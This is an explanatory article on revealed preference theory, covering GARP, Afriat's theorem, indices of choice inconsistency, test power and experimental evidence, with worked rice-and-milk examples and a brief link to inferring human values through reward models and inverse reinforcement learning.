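# How consistent human choices are, and what they can reveal about human values

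## What makes choices consistent, and how is inconsistency measured?

Revealed preference theory is the branch of economics that studies what people's choices imply about what they want. It dates to 1938, when the economist Paul Samuelson proposed describing consumers by what they buy instead of by inner satisfactions that nobody can observe. Its central test checks whether one stable ranking of the options could have produced all of a person's recorded choices. If not, the choices are inconsistent.

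The test matters outside economics because many people try to infer what humans want or value from what they choose. Methods for doing this are called value inference here. They rest on the assumption that choices follow, at least roughly, from preferences. Preferences can't be observed directly, but the assumption can still be tested, because someone whose choices follow from a single ranking cannot choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

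Economists mostly apply the test to purchases from a budget, where prices and income determine what a person could have bought. Other studies record picks from a menu, often of just two options, or sequences of actions, such as the turns a driver takes on the way home. Two machine-learning methods use these other kinds of data. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function an agent pursues from its actions. A reward model is trained on human comparisons to give each output of an AI system a single score, usually on the Bradley–Terry assumption that the gap between two scores determines the odds of choosing one output over the other. Both methods fit one function to many choices, and the economists' test checks whether such a function exists.

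The theory is sharpest for budgets, because prices show how much a shopper gave up.

### Revealed preference and its axioms

Suppose a person has 12 to spend on rice and milk on each of two days, and spends all of it. On Monday rice costs 1 a kilo and milk costs 2 a litre, and the person buys 2 kilos of rice and 5 litres of milk, or (2,5) for short. On Tuesday rice costs 2 and milk costs 1, and the person buys (5,2).

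Tuesday's basket would have cost 5 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 9 at Monday's prices, and Monday's basket would have cost 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 9 at Tuesday's prices. So on each day the person could have bought the other day's basket and had 3 left over, but chose the more expensive basket instead.

Basket A is *revealed preferred* to basket B if the person chose A when B was affordable. The preference is *strict* if B cost less than the person spent. Calling it strict assumes that more is better. On Monday, the person could have bought Tuesday's basket and used the 3 left over to buy extra rice. They chose Monday's basket instead, so they like it at least as much as that larger basket, and therefore more than Tuesday's basket alone. By the same reasoning, Tuesday's choice puts Tuesday's basket strictly above Monday's, so no single ranking fits both choices.

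Under the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, if basket A is revealed preferred to basket B, then B cannot be strictly revealed preferred to A. The *generalized axiom*, GARP, rules out any chain of revealed preferences, however long, that leads back to its start and includes a strict preference. With only two goods, the two axioms are equivalent, so checking pairs of baskets is enough. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, credit the economist Hugh Rose with showing this equivalence in 1958.

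With three goods, a shopper's choices can be inconsistent even when no two of them contradict each other, so comparing purchases two at a time can miss the inconsistency. If the prices on three successive days are (1,2,3), (3,1,2) and (2,3,1), a shopper with 11 to spend each day might buy (2,0,3), then (3,2,0), then (0,3,2). On each day, the next day's basket would have cost only 7, while the previous day's would have cost 12, which is over budget (counting the first day as following the third). No two baskets are therefore revealed preferred to each other, but the first is strictly revealed preferred to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, which forms a cycle.

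Another condition, the *strong axiom*, treats the chosen basket as strictly better than any other basket the person could have afforded, even one that cost the same. It suits a person who always has a single best basket. Most applied work tests GARP instead, mainly because GARP allows for indifference between baskets.

A violation shows that the choices did not all come from picking the best available basket under a single, unchanging ranking that favors more over less. It does not show that anyone made a mistake, since the shopper may have had guests on Tuesday. Dean and Martin (2011), in *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*, call households with cycles irrational, but they describe the word as a linguistic shortcut. They note that tastes can shift between purchases for sensible reasons, and that grouping goods into categories can create cycles that the original purchases did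 not contain.

### Afriat's theorem

Economists usually represent a person's ranking by a *utility function*, which assigns each basket a number, higher for those the person likes better. A set of choices is *rationalizable* if there is a single utility function under which the person always chose the best available option.

Taken literally, that definition is empty. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that a constant function, which gives every basket the same number, rationalizes any purchases whatever: if the person is indifferent between everything, no choice can be wrong. The test needs some further restriction, and for budgets the standard one is that more is better. (A slightly weaker condition will do, that near every basket there is some other basket the person likes more.)

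Under that restriction, GARP is necessary. If the person chose A when B was affordable, A's utility is at least as high as B's, and if B was strictly cheaper, A's utility is higher. In a cycle that violates GARP, each basket's utility would have to be at least as high as the next one's, and strictly higher at least once, so the first basket would have a higher utility than itself, which is impossible.

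More surprisingly, GARP is also sufficient. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that whenever a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, it can be rationalized by a utility function that is continuous, increasing in every good, and concave (a mixture of two baskets has at least as much utility as the corresponding average of their utilities). GARP therefore captures everything that utility maximization implies about purchase data.

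The proof constructs the function, and two days of shopping are enough to show how. Suppose a different shopper, who likes milk, buys (2,5) on Monday as before but (1,10) on Tuesday, when milk is cheap. Tuesday's basket would have cost 21 on Monday, well over the shopper's budget. Monday's basket would have cost 9 on Tuesday, which was within budget. The only revealed preference is therefore for Tuesday's basket over Monday's, so GARP holds.

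Start with the basket that no other beats, Tuesday's, and give it utility 0. Score every basket of r kilos and m litres by how much it costs at Tuesday's prices, relative to the 12 the shopper spent:

2r + m − 12.

Everything affordable on Tuesday gets 0 or less, as it should. Monday's basket gets 9 − 12 = −3, so let −3 be its utility. Now score baskets at Monday's prices, starting from that level:

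−3 + (r + 2m − 12).

Every basket the shopper could afford on Monday gets −3 or less. The utility of any basket is the smaller of its two scores. Tuesday's basket scores 0 and 6, so its utility is 0. Monday's basket scores −3 on both, so its utility is −3. So on each day, the shopper chose a basket with a utility at least as high as that of any other basket they could afford.

With more purchases the recipe is the same, except that each score may need its own slope. For each purchase *t* the analyst needs a utility level *u* and a positive slope *λ* such that, for every other purchase *s*,

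*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ × (cost of basket *s* at *t*'s prices − money spent at *t*).

The inequalities ensure that no other purchase's score gives a chosen basket a value below that basket's own level. GARP makes it possible to find numbers that satisfy them. Because GARP rules out cycles, the analyst can order the purchases and work from the top down. Each new basket gets a level low enough to fit under the scores already built, and its own score is then made steep enough to give every basket above it at least that basket's level. This is always possible because, at the new basket's prices, each basket above it would have cost more than the shopper spent.

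For the original shopper, who bought (2,5) and then (5,2), the recipe cannot start, because each basket beats the other. The inequalities also have no solution. They require Tuesday's level to be at most Monday's level minus 3 times Monday's slope, *λ*, and Monday's level to be at most Tuesday's level minus 3 times Tuesday's slope. Adding them gives the contradiction that zero is at most a negative number.

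Afriat's theorem implies that some utility function fits any consistent set of purchases, but not that this function is the right one. Many others would fit the milk-lover's two purchases just as well. Whenever any increasing function fits, a concave one does too, so no finite list of purchases like these could show that a person's utility is *not* concave. Even a perfect fit to someone's behaviour therefore leaves much about their values undetermined.

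GARP can also be too lenient or too strict for the choices being studied. Dziewulski and colleagues illustrate leniency with a fair coin toss. A bet that pays 1 on heads costs 2, and a bet that pays 1 on tails costs 1. A person with 2 to spend buys one heads bet, although the same money would have bought two tails bets, which pay twice as much with the same probability. This choice passes GARP because a single purchase can never violate it. To catch it, the analyst has to require that people prefer better gambles and test a stricter version of the axiom.

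GARP can be too strict when goods are sold only in whole units. Say someone with 3 to spend buys one unit of good A when A costs 3 and good B costs 2, then buys one unit of B when the prices swap. These choices violate GARP. Yet a person who cares only about the number of units, and not which good they get, would have no reason to choose differently, because the leftover 1 buys nothing. The problem disappears if the person can spend the change on any divisible good, even one the researcher never observes.

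In the budget test, leftover money shows that a preference is strict, but menus and pairs come without prices. A person who picks tea from a menu of tea and coffee may therefore be indifferent between them. In 1966 Marcel Richter gave the exact counterpart of GARP for menus, the *congruence axiom*, but testing it requires the researcher to observe every option the person would have found acceptable. Any other option on the menu then counts as strictly worse. Most studies record only one pick per menu, so researchers usually assume that there are no ties. Picking A over B, B over C and C over A is a contradiction only on that assumption, because a person who is indifferent among the three could make the same picks.

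### From pass or fail to how far off

A set of choices either passes or fails GARP, and one inconsistent purchase in fifty is enough to make it fail. Economists have therefore proposed many indices of how far a set of choices is from consistency. These indices measure different things, and the rice-and-milk shopper gets a different score on nearly every one.

By far the most common measure is the *critical cost efficiency index*, or CCEI, which Afriat introduced in the early 1970s. It measures how far all budgets must be shrunk, by the same proportion, before the violation disappears. Suppose Monday's choice shows a preference only over baskets that cost at most 90 percent of the 12 the shopper spent, or 10.8. Tuesday's basket cost 9 on Monday, so Monday's choice still shows a preference over it. The same is true the other way round, so the cycle remains. At 75 percent, the limit drops to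 9. Each basket now costs exactly as much as the other day's shrunken budget, so neither preference is strict any more and GARP holds. The CCEI is the largest fraction of the original budgets at which GARP holds, here 9/12 = 0.75.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, interpret a CCEI of 0.95 to mean that some utility function ranks each chosen bundle above any bundle more than 5 percent cheaper. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, prefer to interpret the index in terms of overspending. On their interpretation, the example's CCEI of 0.75 means that, whatever the shopper's tastes, at least a quarter of the money spent on one of the two days was unnecessary, though the data don't show which day. If the shopper likes Tuesday's basket at least as much as Monday's, then the 12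 spent on Monday bought something that 9 could have matched. If the shopper likes Monday's basket more, the same is true of Tuesday's spending.

People often shorten this to "the shopper wasted 25 percent of income". Federico Echenique, in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021), calls that reading questionable and also argues that a person with less stable preferences than another can have the better CCEI. Polisson and Quah reply that they see no difficulty in interpreting the index. Both positions seem tenable, because they concern different claims. The careful reading is correct, but it describes the worst single purchase under the most favourable utility function, not total waste. In the example, the unavoidable overspending is 3 of the 24 spent over both days, or 12.5 percent.

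The CCEI also doesn't measure how many cycles a person's choices contain. Someone with one cycle in fifty purchases gets the same score as someone with twenty equally severe cycles.

The *Houtman–Maks index* is the largest share of the choices that are consistent with each other. Dropping either Monday's or Tuesday's purchase leaves only one, which is trivially consistent, so the index is 1/2. The index is easier to interpret on a longer record, where a single slip barely lowers it. A value of 0.941 means that an analyst can keep at most 94.1 percent of the choices and still satisfy GARP.

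This measure doesn't capture how bad each contradiction is. Dean and Martin compare two consumers who each have 10 to spend on two goods, first at prices (2,2) and then at prices (3,1). Consumer A buys (1,4) and then (3,1). Consumer B buys (2,3) and then (3,1). Both contradict themselves, and both score 1/2. By buying the other basket each time, A could have saved 2 and then 3, while B could have saved 2 and then only 1, so a smaller change would remove B's contradiction.

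However, the Houtman–Maks index needs no prices. It works for menus, pairs, or anything else, as long as the analyst can tell whether a set of choices is consistent. That makes it useful where shrinking a budget has no clear meaning. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024), which studies people who have a favourite amount and do not always want more, uses the index because the CCEI requires shrinking every budget toward a fixed point, and there is no obvious point to choose in that setting.

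The *money pump index* measures a cycle by how much a trader could profit from it. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum imagine a trader who knows the shopper's habits, though they take no position on whether real traders exploit anyone like this. The trader buys Monday's basket at Tuesday's prices for 9 and sells it to the shopper at Monday's prices for 12. The trader also buys Tuesday's basket at Monday's prices and sells it to the shopper at Tuesday's prices, again making 3. The shopper ends up with the usual two baskets, and the trader with 6. The index is this profit divided by the shopper's total spending of 24, or 0.25.

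Each cycle has its own money pump index, and the usual summary for a shopper with many cycles is the mean. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, works through a case with three purchases and three violating cycles, whose indices are 5/20, 3/24 and 7/35, for a mean of about 0.19. The case also shows a flaw in averaging, though Kader does not dwell on it. Without the third purchase, only the first cycle remains, and the mean is 0.25. Adding that purchase therefore makes the shopper look more consistent, even though it creates two more violating cycles.

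Averaging also takes a lot of computation. Echenique and colleagues had 26 observations per household, which allow about 4.4 × 10²⁵ potential cycles. Later work proved that computing the exact mean is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it in reasonable time for every large data set. In practice, researchers use only short cycles (Chen and colleagues use pairs) or estimate the mean by sampling, as Kader proposes.

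Dean and Martin (2016), in *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations*, designed the *minimum cost index* to reflect both the number of cycles and their severity. Each revealed preference has a cost, which is the money the shopper could have saved by taking the other basket. The index is the lowest total cost of revealed preferences that must be removed to break every cycle, divided by total spending. In the example, the two revealed preferences each have a cost of 3, and removing either one breaks the cycle. The index is therefore 3/24, or 0.125, the same fraction as the unavoidable overspending calculated above.

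Unlike the CCEI, this measure grows when a person's choices contain more separate cycles of the same kind. Unlike the Houtman–Maks index, it distinguishes Dean and Martin's two consumers, giving A a score of 2/20 and B a score of 1/20. But because it measures inconsistency in money, a small saving need not mean a small difference in how much the person likes the two baskets.

*Varian's index*, from 1990, works like the CCEI, but the analyst can shrink each budget by a different amount and looks for the smallest overall adjustment that makes the choices consistent. For the rice-and-milk shopper, shrinking Monday's budget by a quarter (strictly, slightly more) and leaving Tuesday's alone is enough, an average cut of 1/8.

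*A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, by Apesteguia and Ballester, proposes the *swaps index*, which does not use money. For each candidate ranking of the options, count how many options on each menu rank above the one the person picked, and average this number over all choices. The index is the lowest average that any ranking achieves. If Monday and Tuesday are treated as two choices from a menu holding just these two baskets, every ranking is wrong once by one place, so the index is 1/2. With larger menus, the index also reflects how bad a slip is. Suppose a person follows one ranking of ten options except for one slip, which is a small share of all their choices. The swaps index counts one place if they picked the second-best option from the full menu and nine if they picked the worst, while the Houtman–Maks index is the same in both cases. The ranking that gives the lowest average is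 also a best guess at what the person prefers despite the slips.

Houtman–Maks and swaps can be used on data without prices, but the CCEI, the money pump and the minimum cost index need some substitute for money. If the aim is only to rank people by consistency, the choice of index seems to matter less than you would expect from their definitions. Dean and Martin (2011) compared measures using purchase records from 977 households in the Denver area and found rank correlations of at least 0.80 between every pair they tried. The choice matters more when someone quotes a single value as the degree of a person's rationality. On any of these indices, a perfect score means little if the test has low power, meaning that the budgets gave the person hardly any opportunity to contradict themselves.

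### When a CCEI of 1 hides a violation

A CCEI of 1 normally means that choices are fully consistent, but choices that violate GARP can also have a CCEI of 1. Changing one purchase in the example produces such a case. The shopper buys (2,5) on Monday as before, but (4,4) on Tuesday. At Monday's prices, (4,4) costs 4 + 8 = 12, exactly what the shopper spent, so Monday's basket is revealed preferred to Tuesday's, though not strictly. At Tuesday's prices, Monday's basket still costs 9, less than the shopper spent, so Tuesday's basket is strictly revealed preferred to Monday's. These two preferences form a cycle that includes a strict preference, which violates GARP.

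Multiplying the budgets by any fraction below 1, even 0.999, brings Monday's budget below 12. Tuesday's basket then no longer counts as affordable on Monday, and the cycle disappears. The CCEI is the upper limit of the fractions that remove all cycles, so here it is 1, even though the cycle remains at 1 itself.

| Index | Tuesday's basket is (5,2) | Tuesday's basket is (4,4) | Value at full consistency |
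|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Houtman–Maks | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Money pump | 6/24 | 3/24 | 0 |
| Minimum cost | 3/24 | 0 | 0 |
| Varian (average cut) | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Swaps (two-basket menu) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Like the CCEI, the minimum cost index and Varian's index miss the violation, because the cycle can be broken at no expense where the two baskets cost the same. The money pump index still detects it, because it adds up the cost gaps around the whole cycle rather than using only the smallest one.

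The money pump index and the CCEI can differ greatly. Echenique and colleagues construct a cycle of three purchases with two exact ties and one large gap. With one choice of numbers, the shopper spends 0.1, 0.1 and 1, and could have bought the first basket for 0.01 on the last occasion. The cycle's money pump index is 0.99/1.2, or about 0.83, but its CCEI is 1.

A CCEI of 1 correctly shows that a utility function can fit the data as closely as one likes, but it does not establish that the person passed the test. If the shopper who bought (4,4) liked Tuesday's basket slightly better than Monday's, Tuesday's choice was right and Monday's was off by almost nothing. The saving of 3 that the money pump index counts comes from Tuesday, when a shopper with those preferences made no error.

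Murphy and Banerjee (2014) call these cases cost efficient violations and found that they made up the majority of all violations in three of the four studies they examined. Because this is a share of violations rather than of people, it doesn't show that most participants who scored 1 were inconsistent. But counting a score of 1 as a pass would have missed more than half of the violations in those three studies. Murphy and Banerjee suggest designing experiments so that such cases are rare or impossible. For experiments already run, the remedy is to check GARP directly and report the pass rate, the share of people whose choices show no violation, next to the CCEI.

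## Would random choices have passed the same test?

A pass rate means little until you know how many people would have passed by choosing at random. Suppose the rice-and-milk shopper still has 12 to spend on Monday, when rice costs 1 and milk costs 2, but has 30 on Tuesday, when rice costs 2 and milk costs 1. Any basket that uses up Monday's 12 would cost at most 24 on Tuesday, so the shopper could have bought it then. But the shopper could not have afforded any basket that uses up Tuesday's 30 on Monday, because even the cheapest at Monday's prices, 15 kilos of rice, would have cost 15. So whatever the shopper buys, Tuesday's basket is revealed preferred to Monday's and never the reverse, and everybody passes GARP.

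Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, point out that an experiment cannot produce a violation of GARP if its budget lines don't cross. Real data can come close to this. The paper cites a warning by Blundell, Browning and Crawford that GARP may be a weak test on annual household data, because incomes grow while relative prices stay fairly stable.

### Bronars power

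The *power* of a consistency test is the probability that it detects choices made in a specified non-rational way. The usual specification comes from Gary Becker, who in 1962 imagined consumers spending their whole budget but picking a point on the budget line at random, with every point equally likely. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring a test's power as the share of these random choosers who violate GARP, and his measure has been the most widely used in the literature since.

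In the original example, with 12 to spend on both days, the two budget lines cross at 4 kilos of rice and 4 litres of milk. Monday's basket was affordable on Tuesday only if it holds at most 4 kilos of rice. A random basket on Monday's line can hold anything from 0 to 12 kilos, so this happens one time in three. Similarly, Tuesday's basket was affordable on Monday only if it holds at most 4 litres of milk out of a possible 12, which also has a one in three chance. A violation requires both, so its probability is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The Bronars power is therefore about 11 percent, and 8/9 of random choosers pass.

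By Afriat's theorem, some utility function fits the purchases of anyone who passes the test. For these random choosers, that function would not describe any real preference.

Better prices would not help much, because with only two budgets and two goods the Bronars power is always below 1/4. Suppose the lines cross at *x* kilos of rice, and Monday's budget can buy more rice than Tuesday's. The incriminating share of Monday's line is *x* divided by the most rice Monday's budget can buy. The harmless share of Tuesday's line is *x* divided by the most rice Tuesday's budget can buy, which is larger. The two incriminating shares therefore add up to less than 1, so their product is below 1/4.

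The power gets close to 1/4 when the two budgets are nearly identical, but then the violations are trivial. If milk is 1 percent more expensive than rice on Monday and rice is 1 percent more expensive than milk on Tuesday, nearly a quarter of random choosers violate GARP, but none can have a CCEI below 0.99. Power therefore depends on what counts as a failure. In the original example, it drops from 11 to 9 percent if only a CCEI below 0.95 counts.

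More purchases help a great deal. Suppose Monday's and Tuesday's prices return every week, and the shopper keeps choosing at random. GARP fails as soon as one Monday basket and one Tuesday basket, from any weeks, both fall in their incriminating thirds. After *n* weeks the probability of this is

(1 − (2/3)ⁿ)².

The test's power is 31 percent after two weeks, 64 percent after four and 97 percent after ten. It grows this fast because two weeks give four Monday–Tuesday pairs to compare. If the pairs were independent, the power after two weeks would be 38 percent, but they are not. Aizcorbe raised this lack of independence in 1991 as an objection to power calculations that search all pairs of purchases for violations.

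The test's power grows with the number of purchases because earlier purchases limit what a consistent person may still buy. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) shows how they rule out part of a new budget line, and that the part left over can only shrink as purchases accumulate. For example, the shopper's choice of (2,5) on Monday rules out a third of Tuesday's line.

The test's power also depends on where the budget lines cross. If the shopper had 24 to spend on Tuesday, the two lines would meet only at the corner where all the money goes on rice, and essentially no random choosers would fail the test. Tests that don't involve budgets can also have low power. If someone flips a coin to choose between each pair of three options, their choices form a cycle only one time in four.

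When there are many different prices, there is no simple formula, so researchers simulate many random choosers and count the violations. Andreoni and colleagues did this for two earlier experiments. In one, participants divided money between themselves and another person, at varying rates of exchange between keeping and giving. In the other, they chose gambles, trading a bigger prize against a better chance of winning it. The Bronars power was 75 percent for the giving experiment and 91 percent for the gambling experiment, mainly because the gambling experiment had more budgets.

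### Predictive success

In 1991 the economist Reinhard Selten defended a simple way of scoring theories that only pick out a range of possible outcomes. Take the share of observations that fall inside the range, and subtract the share of all conceivable outcomes that the range covers. Applied to GARP, this gives

predictive success = pass rate − share of random choosers who would pass.

The score runs from −1 to 1. A score of 0 means people pass as often as random choosers do. A score near 1 means nearly everyone passes a test that nearly all random choosers fail.

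If 95 percent of people passed the two-budget test, predictive success would be 0.95 − 0.89, or about 0.06. In the giving experiment slightly fewer participants passed, 91 percent, but only 25 percent of random choosers would have, so predictive success is 0.66. In the gambling experiment only 56 percent passed, but predictive success is still 0.47.

Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, applied Selten's measure to revealed preference tests on a panel of Spanish households. They point out that a high pass rate could be a triumph for economic theory or a warning that its conditions are "so undemanding that almost anything goes". They concluded that using the measure can radically change how well the theory appears to perform.

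However, a low score is easy to misread. Predictive success can never exceed the power of the test, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100 percent. In the two-budget example the maximum is 0.11, so 0.06 is more than half the maximum. People there fail about half as often as random choosers (5 percent against 11 percent), and the score is low mostly because the test is weak. The same 0.06 on a test with 90 percent power would mean that 84 percent of people failed. The pass rate and the power, reported separately, are therefore more informative than predictive success alone.

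### Is uniform randomness the right comparison?

Hardly anyone shops like Bronars's random chooser, whether or not they have stable preferences. Andreoni and colleagues object that uniform randomness doesn't reflect where people actually choose. Suppose every shopper in the example buys mostly whichever good is cheap, rice on Monday and milk on Tuesday. Then no basket lands in the third of its budget where it could be part of a violation. Some of these shoppers may have no stable ranking, but the test cannot detect them, even though its Bronars power is still 1/9.

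Their simplest remedy, the *bootstrap*, builds random choosers from real choices. The researcher pools all the participants' purchases for each budget, then creates each artificial participant by randomly drawing one purchase from each pool. For example, the participants might be the milk-lover from the previous section, who bought (2,5) and then (1,10), and a rice-lover who buys (10,1) and then (5,2). Both pass GARP. An artificial shopper gets one of the two Monday baskets and one of the two Tuesday baskets. One of the four possible combinations, (2,5) with (5,2), is what the original inconsistent shopper bought. The power is therefore 1/4, more than twice the Bronars figure, but it is 0 for the shoppers who buy whatever is cheap.

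When tastes differ between people, the bootstrap produces artificial participants who contradict themselves more than any real person would, because it combines choices from people who like different things. A *weighted bootstrap* reduces this problem by drawing mostly from participants whose other choices were similar, with a bandwidth that sets how similar they have to be. *Jittering* instead keeps each participant's own choices and adds random noise. As the noise increases, the artificial participants go from near copies of the real ones to Bronars's uniform random choosers.

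| Who is choosing | Violate GARP, giving experiment | Violate GARP, gambling experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random choosers (Bronars) | 75% | 91% |
| Simple bootstrap | 77% | 75% |
| Weighted bootstrap, bandwidth 1 | 36% | 49% |
| Weighted bootstrap, bandwidth 0.1 | 15% | 44% |
| Jittering, noise of 10% of the budget line | 26% | 58% |
| The real participants | 9% | 44% |

The gambling experiment is clearly more powerful than the giving experiment against uniform choosers, but not against the simple bootstrap. Predictive success varies even more with the benchmark. For the giving experiment it is 0.66 against uniform choosers, 0.27 against the weighted bootstrap with bandwidth 1, and 0.06 with bandwidth 0.1. At a narrow bandwidth the artificial participants are almost identical to the real ones, so the score has to approach zero however consistent people are, and the 0.06 doesn't show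 that the participants were nearly random. Andreoni and colleagues accept that there is no clearly best bandwidth, because it would depend on how strongly a person's choices on different budgets are actually related.

The disagreement is about how people without stable preferences would choose, and consistency data alone can't resolve it. If researchers assume uniformly random choices, they can at least calculate the expected pass rate before running an experiment.

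For a single person who passed, it may be more useful to measure how close they came to failing. The *Afriat power index*, also from Andreoni and colleagues, is how much all budgets would have to grow before that person's choices violated GARP. The milk-lover's Tuesday basket would have cost 21 on Monday, so the budgets would have to grow by 75 percent. Someone who bought (5, 3.5) on Monday and (3.5, 5) on Tuesday also passes, but an increase of 12.5 percent would be enough, because each basket would have cost 13.5 on the other day. The second person's pass is better evidence of consistency, because a small slip would have violated GARP.

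Some people's consistency is hard to test with any set of budgets. In the giving experiment, 28 percent of participants always kept everything. Their choices are perfectly consistent and lie so far from where the budget lines cross that small errors would not produce a violation.

### Treating randomness as the default

Power describes a test and predictive success describes a group of people, so neither shows whether a particular person chooses more consistently than chance. Researchers have mostly judged individuals by a cutoff on the CCEI, often 0.95. Hal Varian said in 1991 that he had suggested that value mainly for sentimental reasons.

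Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2025), in *Are Consumers (Approximately) Rational?*, replace the fixed cutoff with a statistical test. Their null hypothesis is that the person chooses randomly, and they reject it only if there is sufficient evidence of approximate utility maximization. A person who chooses randomly, in their sense, draws the proportions of the goods from some distribution, without regard to prices or income. The distribution can be anything, so the researcher doesn't have to assume that it is uniform.

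The test is a permutation test, and it works like this:

1. Compute the CCEI of the person's actual choices.
2. Keep the budgets as they were, but shuffle the proportions between them, scaling each basket up or down so that it uses up its new budget.
3. Compute the CCEI of the shuffled choices, and repeat for every possible shuffle.
4. The p-value is the share of all arrangements, including the actual one, with a CCEI at least as high as the real one.

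If the person ignores prices, every arrangement was equally likely, so the real CCEI should not be unusually high. A shopper who bought rice and milk in the ratio 5 to 2 on Monday and 2 to 5 on Tuesday, buying more of whichever was cheaper each day, has a CCEI of 1. Swapping the proportions gives the original inconsistent shopper, whose CCEI is 0.75. Only one of the two arrangements has a CCEI as high as 1, so the p-value is 1/2. With two purchases, the p-value can never be lower, however sensible the choices. Rejecting randomness at the 5 percent level takes at least four purchases, which have 24 possible arrangements.

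*Are consumers rational?*, the working-paper version (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021), gives an example with nine purchases. The CCEI is 0.984, which would clear most cutoffs. Of the 362,880 possible arrangements, 2.49 percent score at least as high, so the test rejects randomness at the 5 percent level but not at the 1 percent level. With fifty purchases there are more than 3 × 10⁶⁴ arrangements, so the researchers use a random sample of 10,000.

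The test wrongly rejects randomness no more often than its significance level, whatever the number of purchases, but how often it correctly rejects randomness depends heavily on that number. Cherchye and colleagues simulated people who chose between two goods and wasted at most 1 percent of each budget. At the 5 percent level, the test correctly rejected randomness for 2 percent of them after six purchases, 22 percent after eight, 63 percent after ten and practically all after fourteen. With sixteen goods instead of two, eight purchases were enough to reject it for 98 percent.

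They then applied the test to an earlier experiment on giving, in which each person made fifty choices. At the 1 percent level, it rejected randomness for 72 percent of the 76 participants who divided money between themselves and one other person, and for 83 percent of the 65 who could give to either of two others. It did so for only 10 percent of supermarket shoppers.

A person may have clear preferences even if the test doesn't reject randomness for them. Cherchye and colleagues describe a household in which Ann and Bob are equally likely to do the weekly shopping. Ann always buys two units of cereal and one of milk, and Bob always buys one of cereal and two of milk. Both know what they want, but the household counts as a random consumer because its proportions don't respond to prices. The test also can't reject randomness for someone who always wants the same proportions, because shuffling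 identical proportions changes nothing. The theory has to exclude such tastes by assuming that more of any single good is always better.

### How many observations are enough?

In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) ask how far from rational a person has to be before the test will probably detect it, instead of choosing one kind of random behaviour. They use statistical learning theory, which studies how much data it takes to approximate an unknown function.

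They assume that the person follows a fixed rule from prices and income to purchases, and that the rule is smooth, meaning that a small change in prices or income changes purchases by at most a known multiple *L* of that change. The budgets are random draws. The distance between two rules is the average gap between the baskets they lead to. *ε* is the smallest distance from rational behaviour that the researcher wants to detect.

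A rational person always passes the revealed preference test. With enough purchases, any smooth rule that fits them all is probably close to a person's true rule, even at prices the researcher never observed. So if the true rule is more than *ε* from every rational one, then no rational rule fits the data and the person fails the test, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, where *δ* is a risk of error that the researcher picks.

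For *k* goods, a sufficient number of observations is of the order of

(1/*ε*²) × [ln²(1/*ε*) × (*L*/*ε*)ᵏ⁺¹ + ln(1/*δ*)].

Raising the confidence level adds little to the bound, because *δ* appears only inside a logarithm. Greater precision adds much more. Leaving logarithms aside, halving *ε* multiplies the first term by 32 with two goods and by 128 with four. Because this is an upper bound that covers every smooth rule and leaves out a constant, it can't be used to plan how many purchases an experiment needs.

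The simulations are less discouraging. Gauthier and colleagues started from rational demand for four goods and added a distortion of adjustable size. The distortion broke a symmetry that rational demand must have. For example, after correcting for purchasing power, rice purchases must respond to the price of milk exactly as milk purchases respond to the price of rice. For each size of distortion, they looked for the smallest sample in which the test rejected at least 90 percent of the time. On their fitted line, halving the distortion raised the required sample by about 37 percent, far less than 128-fold. Small distortions still took large samples to detect, even though the simulated prices varied more than prices in real data usually do.

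Tests of more specific theories generally needed fewer observations. Expected utility, which says that people weigh the value of each outcome by its probability, needed the fewest. So when a basic GARP test rarely rejects while tests of expected utility often do, the reason may be partly that the expected utility tests have more power, and not only that expected utility describes people less well.

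Gauthier and colleagues present their theorems mainly as proof that such guarantees exist. Applying them requires knowing *L*, and nobody observes how smooth a person's behaviour is at prices they have never faced. The guarantee is also about people who depart from rationality systematically, always buying the same things at the same prices, so it doesn't cover Bronars's random chooser, who might buy something different if the same prices came up again.

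## How often do people violate consistency in budget experiments?

In experiments where each person makes dozens of choices, most people violate GARP at least once. Their violations tend to be small, though, and random choices are far less consistent.

Experiments give the clearest test of consistency. The experimenter sets the prices, so the budget lines can cross often, and participants make all their choices in one sitting, which leaves their tastes little time to change. To give the choices real consequences, the experimenter usually draws one budget at random at the end and gives participants whatever they chose from it.

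### Snacks, gifts and gambles

In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry tested 31 second-graders (about 7 years old), 42 sixth-graders (about 11) and 55 undergraduates. Each participant saw 11 lists of three to seven combinations of bags of potato chips and boxes of juice, and circled a favourite on each list. The combinations on each list came from a single budget line, so participants didn't need to do any arithmetic. They had 30 seconds per list, and later went through all the lists again and could change their choices.

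In their final choices, 26 percent of the second-graders, 62 percent of the sixth-graders and 65 percent of the undergraduates passed GARP. Under the bootstrap, only 2 percent of random choosers would have passed.

The mean CCEI hardly differed between the groups, at 0.93, 0.96 and 0.94. Since everyone who passes has a CCEI of 1, the undergraduates who failed must have averaged about 0.83, and the second-graders who failed about 0.91. Fewer undergraduates than second-graders contradicted themselves, but those who did were further from consistent. This may be because the undergraduates cared less about chips and juice, as Harbaugh and colleagues suspected.

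Harbaugh and colleagues had first tried graduate students and economics professors as the adult comparison. Most of these adults spent the whole budget on one good because they cared more about avoiding an embarrassing violation than about the snacks. They explained afterwards that they knew this would satisfy GARP.

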